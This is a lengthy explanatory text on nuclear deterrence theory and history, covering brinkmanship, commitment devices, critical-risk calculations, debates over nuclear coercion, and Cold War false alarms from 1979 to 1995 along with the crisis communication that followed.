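A secure arsenal lets a government retaliate, but, as Zagare objected, a rational leader may have no reason to do so once deterrence has failed. Retaliation may even provoke another attack with weapons the enemy has kept in reserve.

When the threat protects a government's own country, even a slight chance of revenge may be enough to deter. Extended deterrence, which means threatening nuclear retaliation to protect an ally, is harder. The United States promised to protect Western Europe this way because the Soviet army was much stronger than NATO's forces there. If that army attacked, the president would have to decide whether to risk American cities that were still intact. French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

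Western Europe was also a large prize. If the Soviet gain in the running example were 100 instead of 10, the chance that the defender has the will to respond (w) would have to exceed about 12 percent instead of 2.2 percent. Extended deterrence may therefore need a higher w in the cases where w is likely to be lower.

### Giving up the choice

The threat is hard to believe because the defender can back out later. Most remedies make backing out costly or impossible.

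A government can make a threat more believable by staking its reputation on it. In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the president to defend Taiwan, and Schelling cites it as a way of making a threat a matter of national honour. If the United States then gave way, it would lose more than the territory, because allies and rivals elsewhere would doubt its promises. Slantchev points out that this works only if a government cares about the future, expects the contest to last, and thinks others will judge it in one place by what it did in another. Reputation is also a poor reason to fight an all-out nuclear war, since there would be few later contests in which to use it.

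American troops in Europe were a firmer commitment. They could not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but an invasion would have killed tens of thousands of them, and even a president who cared little about Europe would have had to respond. Strategists called such a force a tripwire. The troops also made it harder to use "salami tactics", taking something in steps too small to justify a war. Slantchev imagines Soviet advisers arriving in East Germany, then tank brigades, then a closure of the road to West Berlin. With American troops in the way, the last steps would require a large, unmistakable attack. But a tripwire only ensures that the United States joins the war, and the president would still have to choose whether to use nuclear weapons.

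A leader can also hand that choice to someone more likely to carry out the threat. Some proposals would have given West Germany direct control over NATO nuclear weapons, because Germans would have had more reason than Americans to use them against an invading army. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to commanders in some circumstances. Delegation makes it more likely that an officer will fire against the leader's wishes.

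Another tactic is to leave the opponent with the last chance to avoid war. Slantchev illustrates it with a simplified version of the Cuban missile crisis in which each side loses 10 if there is a war. If the United States bombs the missile sites, the Soviet Union would lose 15 by doing nothing and 10 by fighting, so it fights. If the United States imposes a blockade, the Soviet Union loses only 2 by turning its ships back. It would lose 10 by running the blockade, because the Americans would go to war rather than accept a humiliation they count as a loss of 15. The Soviet Union therefore turns back, and the blockade succeeds without a war even though both governments are willing to fight if challenged.

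These commitments are dangerous if both sides make them at once. A commitment works only if the opponent sees it before making his own, so each side has a reason to hurry.

### Automatic retaliation

The most extreme commitment removes human choice. Khrushchev claimed that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. Anyone who believed him would have had no reason to ask whether Berlin was worth a nuclear war to the Soviet Union.

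The Soviet Union later built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked once someone had switched it on:

1. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors looked for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

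A person therefore still made the final decision. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have made Soviet threats more believable to Americans. Its main use was to ensure that killing the Soviet leaders would not prevent retaliation. Leaders who could rely on that had less reason to launch missiles on a doubtful warning.

Some American writers have called for an American Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes threats more believable. They asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to give certain kinds of military help. Some respondents read an ambiguous warning, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

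Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made respondents more willing to give in. Automation increased the threat's effect in all three samples, though not consistently on the same measures. It also had drawbacks for Russia, because automated threats made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the ambiguous warning did. The public also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

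The respondents were told that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove that it did and that nobody could switch it off. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building one. The main danger, as Slantchev explains, is a false alarm that nobody is there to question. Automation therefore raises f, the chance of being struck despite holding back, as well as w. A country that only wants to deter attacks on its own cities gains little from automation, because its threat is already believable enough. Automation is more tempting to a government whose threats few people would otherwise believe, such as Russia in the Estonian scenario.

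### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was that a government can believably threaten to take steps that might lead to nuclear war, even if it would never start one on purpose.

He illustrated this with two mountain climbers tied together by a rope. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives way, the threat is absurd, because both would die. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. The other climber may then give way, even though he is sure his partner does not want to fall.

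Schelling's other illustration was a game of chess with an extra outcome, "disaster", which is worse for both players than losing. In the simplest version, disaster occurs as soon as White's knight and Black's queen are both across the centre line. Whichever player crosses first keeps the other from crossing, because nobody would knowingly cause the disaster.

Now suppose that when both pieces are across, a referee rolls a die, and disaster occurs only on a one. The second player might decide to cross after all. If the roll isn't a one, the first player has to withdraw his piece or face another roll. The total chance of disaster is 17 percent after one roll, 31 percent after two and 42 percent after three (1 − (5/6)³). Neither player chooses disaster, but each can make it more likely until the other withdraws. In brinkmanship, a state puts pressure on an opponent in the same way, by raising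 the shared risk of a war that neither side wants.

In a real crisis, the risk comes from false warnings, misread maps, broken navigation equipment and officers who exceed their orders. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, adds that an army might attack its enemy's communications for ordinary military reasons and seem to be preparing to disarm the enemy. Brinkmanship depends on leaders not being fully in control, because if both sides could prevent every accident, they would have no shared risk to manipulate.

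The American troops in Europe therefore also served to make it likely that a Soviet invasion would become a war between nuclear-armed powers, which might escalate whether or not the president wanted it to.

Schram shows that this only partly solves the problem. The risk of escalation helps deter the attacker by making war worse for it, but it also makes war worse for the defender. A defender who was already reluctant to fight for an ally may become more so, and may then need larger conventional forces to make fighting worthwhile. This could help explain why NATO kept paying for large armies after it had nuclear weapons.

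### How much risk is worth running

How much risk a government will accept depends on what it stands to win or lose. Suppose it expects its opponent to give way eventually, unless the crisis gets out of control first. Let W be the value of winning, C the loss from conceding, D the loss from disaster, and q the chance of disaster.

- Standing firm is worth (1 − q)W − qD.
- Conceding is worth −C.

Standing firm is better when (1 − q)W − qD > −C, which rearranges to

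q < (W + C) / (W + D)

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the greatest chance of disaster worth running to win. If W and C are both 10 and D is 1,000, the critical risk is 20/1,010, or about 2 percent. The political scientist Robert Powell calls it a state's "resolve" and gives the same derivation in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003). Ellsberg's critical risk, described earlier, was instead the chance of an enemy strike at which a government would rather strike first.

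| Situation | W | C | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Conceding would also damage the government's reputation | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Conceding would bring down the government | 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 20.8% |
| A missile defence halves the loss | 10 | 10 | 500 | 3.9% |

Only the government facing its own overthrow would accept even one roll of Schelling's die. The others would need a crisis in which the risk built up much more slowly. At half a percent a day, the total risk would reach about 2 percent on the fourth day.

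The table also shows that even when two arsenals are equally destructive, the side with more at stake can accept more risk. This often favours a country defending itself over a distant power defending an ally, which is another reason extended deterrence is difficult.

Powell found that a missile defence would make the United States somewhat freer to act against a small nuclear state, but would probably raise the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States unless it worked extremely well. This is because even a government that isn't overconfident will rationally push harder if it expects to lose less. In the table, halving the loss almost doubles the highest risk the government will accept, so the expected damage at that limit hardly changes, from 19.8 without the defence to 19.6 with it.

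### Why uncertainty causes crises

In Powell's model, a crisis occurs only when each government thinks it may be the more resolute. If both knew which was more resolute, the less resolute one would back down before running any risk, because it would know that it was going to back down eventually.

Powell compares such a crisis to an auction in which governments bid risk instead of money. The side willing to hold out longer wins, but the crisis ends when the other side quits, so both run only as much risk as the loser was willing to accept. As the crisis continues, each side learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought.

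States in this model are cautious. Suppose each thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent. It would accept a 10 percent risk if that guaranteed victory, but holding out longer makes victory more likely, not certain, and the risk keeps growing.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without anyone deciding on it, accepted some of that risk, and deliberately used it to influence Moscow. Powell cites this finding, which answers a common objection to brinkmanship theory, that real leaders hate taking nuclear risks. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the same crisis, and their results suggest it came very close to the brink. These numbers depend on guesses about how much each leader valued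 winning and feared war.

Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) presents an earlier model in which the two sides take turns to escalate or quit. In this model, the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win. The outcome depends on what the opponent believes about a state's resolve as well as on the resolve itself.

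Reduced uncertainty may also explain why the later Cold War was calmer. The crises over Berlin and Cuba showed each superpower roughly where the other would stand firm, so neither had as much reason to test the other again. If so, the calm depended on what the two governments had learned through dangerous crises, and a new pair of nuclear rivals would start without that knowledge.

### Does a larger arsenal win crises?

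In the formula, a government that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued that this favors the side with more nuclear weapons. In 2013 he examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its goals. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he called the finding "strong and unambiguous" and said it held up in many tests.

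Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), published in the same issue, supported the opposite conclusion. They studied compellent threats, which demand that an opponent change what it is doing or give something up, whereas deterrent threats demand only that it hold back. Their book chapter *Standoffs* (2017) gives the evidence in more detail. It covers 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, and counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

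| | Nuclear challengers | Non-nuclear challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Demands over territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 16 percent of the time when the target had none, compared with 33 percent in all other cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference in success between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers after allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. The second row of the table also counts against the idea that nuclear weapons make governments more willing to raise the risk.

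Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85 percent of the cases in the crisis database Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat because American aircraft helped rescue the hostages and Moscow denounced the operation, even though neither superpower had threatened the other.

Another writer on Duck of Minerva pointed out that their own measure, the success rate, doesn't account for the size of the demand, and a strong state may ask for more. If one country demands 90 percent of a disputed territory, another demands 30 percent, and each succeeds half the time, they score the same even though the first has much more bargaining power. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the book, Kyle Beardsley added that ambitious states and those in dangerous places are more likely to build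 nuclear weapons, which may distort any comparison. He also questioned the book's way of deciding which side is the "challenger". In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States made the demand, but the Soviet Union had moved first.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) suggests that both camps have misread the record. It argues that governments usually know the nuclear balance before they enter a crisis. Those that expect to lose stay out, so the crises that happen are between well-matched opponents, and the outcome depends on how each side signals its resolve. The balance should matter more when a threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to stay out. A 2024 draft of the paper puts the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent.

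The two original findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly studied threats against countries without nuclear weapons. Only four of the failed nuclear threats they list were against nuclear-armed countries, three by the Soviet Union against China and one by India against Pakistan. Their evidence is strong against the idea that having the bomb lets a country coerce others. It is much weaker on whether a larger arsenal helped in the confrontations between Washington and Moscow, which were too few to settle the question statistically. It is also not evidence against deterrence, since threats to defend one's own survival are much easier to believe.

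### The stability–instability paradox

If neither side will start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, minor disputes may become safer to fight over. Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and it became known as the stability–instability paradox. The superpowers fought each other's allies or armed each other's enemies in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan without attacking each other's homelands. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

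The stability-instability paradox holds that nuclear deterrence makes small wars safer to fight. This conflicts with brinkmanship, which relies on the risk that a small war will get out of control. A tripwire carries a nuclear risk only if a small war might escalate, and in that case small wars are not safe to fight.

Powell combined the two ideas in a 2015 model in which a challenger chooses how much military force to use. Using more force makes the challenger more likely to win but also raises the risk of nuclear war. When that risk rises steeply with force, large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely. Snyder thought small wars were possible because states were confident that nuclear war would not happen, but in Powell's model states keep wars small because they fear it might.

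A challenger may therefore look for a military option that can succeed while keeping escalation within the limits it has set. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent only if the challenger has such an option.

But fear of escalation does not always produce restraint. In Schram's model, the risk of nuclear escalation grows with the length of the war, and evenly matched armies fight for longer. If a war has a 1 percent monthly risk of turning nuclear and an even contest would otherwise last about five months, the chance that it ends in a nuclear exchange is nearly 5 percent. If one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, the war is shorter and the risk falls to less than 2 percent.

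A government that fears nuclear war may therefore use overwhelming force to end a conflict quickly. Schram suggests this explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956 despite the possibility of Western intervention. A more restrained campaign might have lasted longer and given the West more time to intervene.

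## Detecting an attack and knowing who launched it

A threat of retaliation depends on the victim detecting the attack and knowing whom to punish. In the inequality, a is the chance that it does both. A warning system can also report an attack that isn't happening. Brinkmanship exploits this risk, which adds to f, the chance that a country is struck even though it has held back.

### From launch to decision

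By the late 1970s the United States watched for missiles with satellites, which detected the infrared glow of burning rocket motors, and with ground radars, which tracked the missiles and warheads themselves. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, called this combination a critical design feature. Few things that look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor also look like a warhead to a radar.

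The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre in Maryland. These three also received some of the sensor data directly. Hart and Goldwater's description and the warning times in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) suggest that an attack with Soviet land-based missiles would have gone roughly like this:

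1. Within the first few minutes, satellites detect the launch. The warheads are still 25 to 30 minutes away.
2. Duty officers at the command posts hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. These calls were common. In 1979 there were 1,544 for harmless events or changes to the sensors, and 78 for detections that might have been a threat.
3. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bombers and command aircraft get ready to escape.
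4. With about 15 minutes left, radars pick up the missiles and confirm their tracks.
5. A "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who has perhaps three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate.
6. About 30 minutes after launch, the first warheads land.

As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

Missiles from submarines near the coast allowed much less time. In the late 1960s, American radars gave only three to seven minutes' warning of them. These missiles could also have destroyed radars and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived.

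Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellites were slow to arrive and unreliable. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at the edge of the Earth, against black space, so they could not watch the oceans for submarine launches.

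### Why a missile revealed its owner

Once its motor stops, a missile coasts along a path that depends almost entirely on gravity. Measuring its position and speed by radar is therefore enough to estimate where it came from and where it will land. Only a few countries had long-range nuclear missiles, and rivals had already mapped their fixed silos, so an attacker could hardly expect to remain anonymous.

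Officers could also use a missile's track to recognize a harmless launch. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that the Soviet Union made about 50 to 60 test launches a year, and that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading in harmless directions. On the night of 14 March 1980, one of the missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands seemed able to reach Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), by Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reports that the call ended after five minutes, once the officers had worked out that the missiles would land in the Soviet Far East.

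Submarine-launched missiles were a partial exception, because a track that begins in the open ocean does not identify the owner. But few navies had such submarines, so there were few suspects. A bomb smuggled in by ship or truck would be much harder to trace, because it leaves no plume or track. In 1960 the United States was planning a "bomb alarm" network to report any nuclear explosion on its territory at once, but this would have shown only where the bomb went off.

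Such a bomb might start a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, found the idea mainly in fiction. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, a bomb of unknown origin hits Tel Aviv, and Egypt bombs Washington. The Americans then retaliate against Russia because someone has to decide within minutes. The real superpowers were less vulnerable to such a provocation because a single explosion does not look like an attempt to destroy a thousand missiles, and a government whose forces are safe can take time to investigate.

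### Why one sensor is not enough

Attacks are so rare that even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year. The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of attack. The chance of a false alarm on a given day is 1/365, or about 0.00274, so by Bayes' rule the chance that an alarm is real is

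0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00274)

or about 1 in 2,740. Now suppose there are two sensors that fail independently. They both give a false alarm on the same day with probability (1/365)², or 7.5 in a million. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is 1/(1 + 7.5), or about 12 percent.

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm from one sensor is real | Alarm from two independent sensors is real |
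|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5% | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27% | 99% |

The same alarm is much more convincing in a crisis. In the running example, a government with secure forces would prefer to strike first only if it thought an enemy strike was at least about 44 percent likely. For a government with exposed forces, that threshold would be less than 4 percent. At the crisis level in the bottom row, an alarm from a single sensor would be enough for the second government to attack, but not the first.

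In a real attack, the two alarms should come within minutes of each other. If officers ignore any pair that comes more than ten minutes apart, the chance that a pair means a real attack rises from 12 percent to about 91 percent. But if one false alarm in a hundred occurs on both sensors at once, that chance falls below 4 percent. Two sensors are therefore of little use if they share a computer that can fail.

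The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD had expressed no confidence in any of them. The next two years were worse. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Odom because a West Coast radar had indicated, with "high confidence", that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the duty officer decided not to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

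### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that earlier false alarms had looked odd, but this one had all the signs of an attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the cause was a test scenario that had entered the live display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it.

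Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the screens did not match the sensor data. The satellites were working and had detected no launches. The screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles, but the radars had detected none. A single fault had produced what looked like reports of the same attack from two kinds of sensor, and the officers found this out by checking the direct feeds. Brown says they dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's formal assessment.

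Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though he was not aboard. How far the alert reached the nuclear forces is disputed. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Minuteman crews received a preliminary warning, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says bombers and missiles were on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. He had reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in a secret memorandum less than two weeks after the event. His account is also compatible with the missile crews having received a preliminary warning.

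The popular claim that someone loaded the wrong training tape is also doubtful. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow moved into the live display and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Carter's deputy national security adviser, David Aaron, complained that it was "not possible to figure out what happened", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

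Sources disagree about the date of the 3 a.m. telephone call. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and that word of the mistake came one minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter. The National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November, and UPI (2019) puts that day's alarm at 3 a.m. But Forden puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and a newspaper report summarised in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) also places it in the morning. Kimball (2019), in another version of the Global Issues article, dates the call to 3 June 1980. The June date is not certain, but it fits better. That alarm came in the middle of the night, and its displays of 200 and 2,020 missiles are closer to Brzezinski's 2,200 than the 1,400 that the National Security Archive gives for November.

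A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment caused the June alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD told the command by telephone that it had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes of the first warning, bomber crews were ordered to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the alarm began, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's own screens received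 their data by another route and never showed an attack.

The officers soon realised the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers were random and differed between command posts. The alert still lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater say was meant to close the incident. As a side effect, the conference sent the Pacific Command's airborne command post into the air. No bombers taxied or took off.

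Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false warnings returned despite a software fix, and bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed the chip, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again. Random 2s also cannot explain every false number, since one screen had shown 9,000 missiles during a six-second fault on 28 May and another showed six on 6 June. NORAD changed the format of the test message and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

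### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian alarm of 1995

Declassified documents cover the American alarms in detail. Accounts of the other two depend mostly on what participants said afterwards and on technical reconstruction.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received data from the new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American launch, then more, up to five. Forden, Podvig and Postol think that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor at an unusual angle. They call this a guess, though it fits Podvig's later finding that the software could not handle reflected sunlight. The Soviet Union soon added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from a different direction.

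Petrov judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be massive. The same reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when the false alarm showed an enormous attack. It could also have been wrong, since a real attack might have been a small strike aimed at the Soviet leaders.

Petrov's judgement mattered in 1983, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates his role when it says that only his doubts stopped the Soviets from launching. He checked satellite warnings before they went to the main warning centre, and he did not control any missiles. The alarm may have reached the General Staff automatically, since Petrov's later account suggests that its officers were calling him for information.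 Podvig argues that early warning had only a limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, and there is no clear evidence that Soviet forces went on alert.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it resembled an American Trident missile, possibly one meant to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. A notice sent before the launch evidently failed to prevent the alarm. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects the president with his military advisers.

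The rocket was flying away from Russia. Forden reasons that Yeltsin's display must also have shown no attack, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. This is hard to reconcile with Forden's statement that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. Yeltsin's use of the device shows that the warning reached the top of the government, but not that he was close to ordering a launch.

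### Launch on warning

A false alarm is most dangerous when a government plans to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive. But this policy can save missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, which raises s and makes a first strike less attractive.

Wohlstetter rejected launch on warning in 1960 because it left too little time to decide, but both superpowers later made it possible. A 1972 Soviet design combined satellites and radars into a system fast enough for it. In the late 1970s the United States added a "launch under attack" option to its war plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought this weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Podvig points out that the short time makes assessment and decision almost automatic, so there may be no chance to correct an error.

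Suppose a country has one serious false alarm a year, and each alarm has a 1 percent chance of leading it to launch. Its rival's f is then at least 0.01 a year, even if neither government wants a war. Over 30 years, the chance of an accidental attack would be about 26 percent. If both countries had false alarms like this, each would add to the other's f.

Precautions can also raise f if the other side sees them and misunderstands. After the November 1979 alarm, Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert or Soviet leaders had only read about it in the newspapers. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a defense official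 said only that he hoped they had good safeguards.

### Accidents and decisions

Schelling wrote in 1960 that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can prompt a decision, but someone still has to choose to attack, and that choice depends on what they expect to happen if they wait. Schelling therefore treated accidental war as a problem of deterrence.

Judging a nuclear policy requires more than counting accidents. Keeping bombers in the air may cause more crashes but make accidental war less likely, because a government whose bombers are safely airborne can wait. Cutting the number of weapons might reduce accidents but leave the remaining forces so exposed that leaders feel they must act at once.

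The American alarms fit his argument well. Equipment failed, and people checked the sensors and chose not to act. Starting the bombers' engines protected the planes without committing anyone to an attack, which is why Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent. But the fact that all four alarms ended peacefully is weak evidence that the danger was small. If each had had a 10 percent chance of causing war, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that none did. None of the American alarms came during a crisis like the one over Cuba, and Scott Sagan has suggested that officials would have been more nervous if one had.

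Schelling's distinction is also less useful when a leader has only a few minutes and false information. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was already convinced that the United States had to hit back. A person would still have made the decision, but most of what he knew would have come from a faulty computer. Launch on warning removes the time people used to catch the errors of 1979 and 1980, and automated retaliation may take the decision out of human hands altogether.

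Schelling also warned that if an accident puts both sides on high alert, whichever stands down first may be exposed to attack, while staying on alert makes further accidents more likely. He wanted the two governments to work out in advance how they could stand down together.

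## Signals, tacit bargaining and the hotline

Two governments that want to stand down together need a way to tell each other what they are doing. Enemies can do some of this without talking.

### Agreeing without talking

Schelling used the term tacit bargaining for cases in which each side adjusts its behaviour to what it expects of the other, without negotiating. In informal experiments described in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he offered an imaginary prize to pairs who named the same side of a coin, 36 of 42 people said heads. Theorists call such choices focal points. A focal point doesn't have to be the best option, but it has to stand out, so that each person expects the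 other to choose it.

Suppose two armies could stop at any of ten lines on a map, and the fighting ends only if both pick the same one. If they choose at random, they will match 10 percent of the time. If one line is a river and each army has an 80 percent chance of choosing it, they will match about 64 percent of the time.

Schelling thought that wars stay limited through tacit agreement on conspicuous limits. "No nuclear weapons" is a conspicuous limit, while "only small nuclear weapons" is not, because nothing obvious separates a small bomb from a slightly larger one. In the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, both sides showed restraint that they had not negotiated. The United States used no nuclear weapons and mostly kept its bombers south of the Chinese border, and communist aircraft did not attack American bases in Japan. Soviet pilots secretly fought the Americans in planes with Chinese or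 North Korean markings, and the US government kept quiet about it.

These limits may have had other causes. American allies opposed using the bomb, and American commanders wanted to save a limited stockpile for a possible war with the Soviet Union. The 38th parallel was a conspicuous line, but it did not stop either side in the same war. North Korea invaded across it, and American-led forces later crossed it going north, despite indirect warnings that China would then intervene. Washington never asked Beijing whether to take the warnings seriously (Freeman and McFarland, 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*), and China entered the war.

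Schelling did not want governments to rely on tacit limits. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes his warning that the two sides in the next war might not arrive at limits in time unless they could negotiate explicitly.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

A message is of little use if the listener has no reason to believe it. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that a bluffer or a liar would avoid because they would lose too much by it.

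Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is about to attack. The rival promises that it isn't. An attacker would make the same promise, so the estimate stays at 30 percent. Now suppose the rival grounds its bombers. If 80 percent of peaceful governments would do this, but only 10 percent of those planning an attack, the estimate falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8)

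or about 5 percent.

Cheap talk can still convey information when both sides want the listener to know the truth. Two people trying to meet in New York have no reason to lie to each other about when they will arrive. Nuclear rivals have some reason to be truthful, since both want to avoid an accidental war, but each may also gain by exaggerating its resolve.

Actions can be more convincing than words, but the other side may be slow to learn of them. Khrushchev sent Kennedy a defiant letter on 24 October 1962, after ordering ships bound for Cuba to turn back, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). Naval reports took hours to reach the White House, so that morning Kennedy's advisers were still planning to intercept ships that had turned around.

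Actions are also easy to misread. Three days later the U.S. Navy dropped grenade-sized depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew could not be sure whether the charges were a signal or an attack.

### Letters and go-betweens in October 1962

Khrushchev's conciliatory letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow by messenger at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The heading of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962) gives 9:15 p.m. as the time it went to the White House. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* recounts that translating, transmitting and delivering it took more than eleven hours. The Soviet embassy in Washington was no better off, since it sent its coded reports home by commercial telegram and depended on the messenger not to delay.

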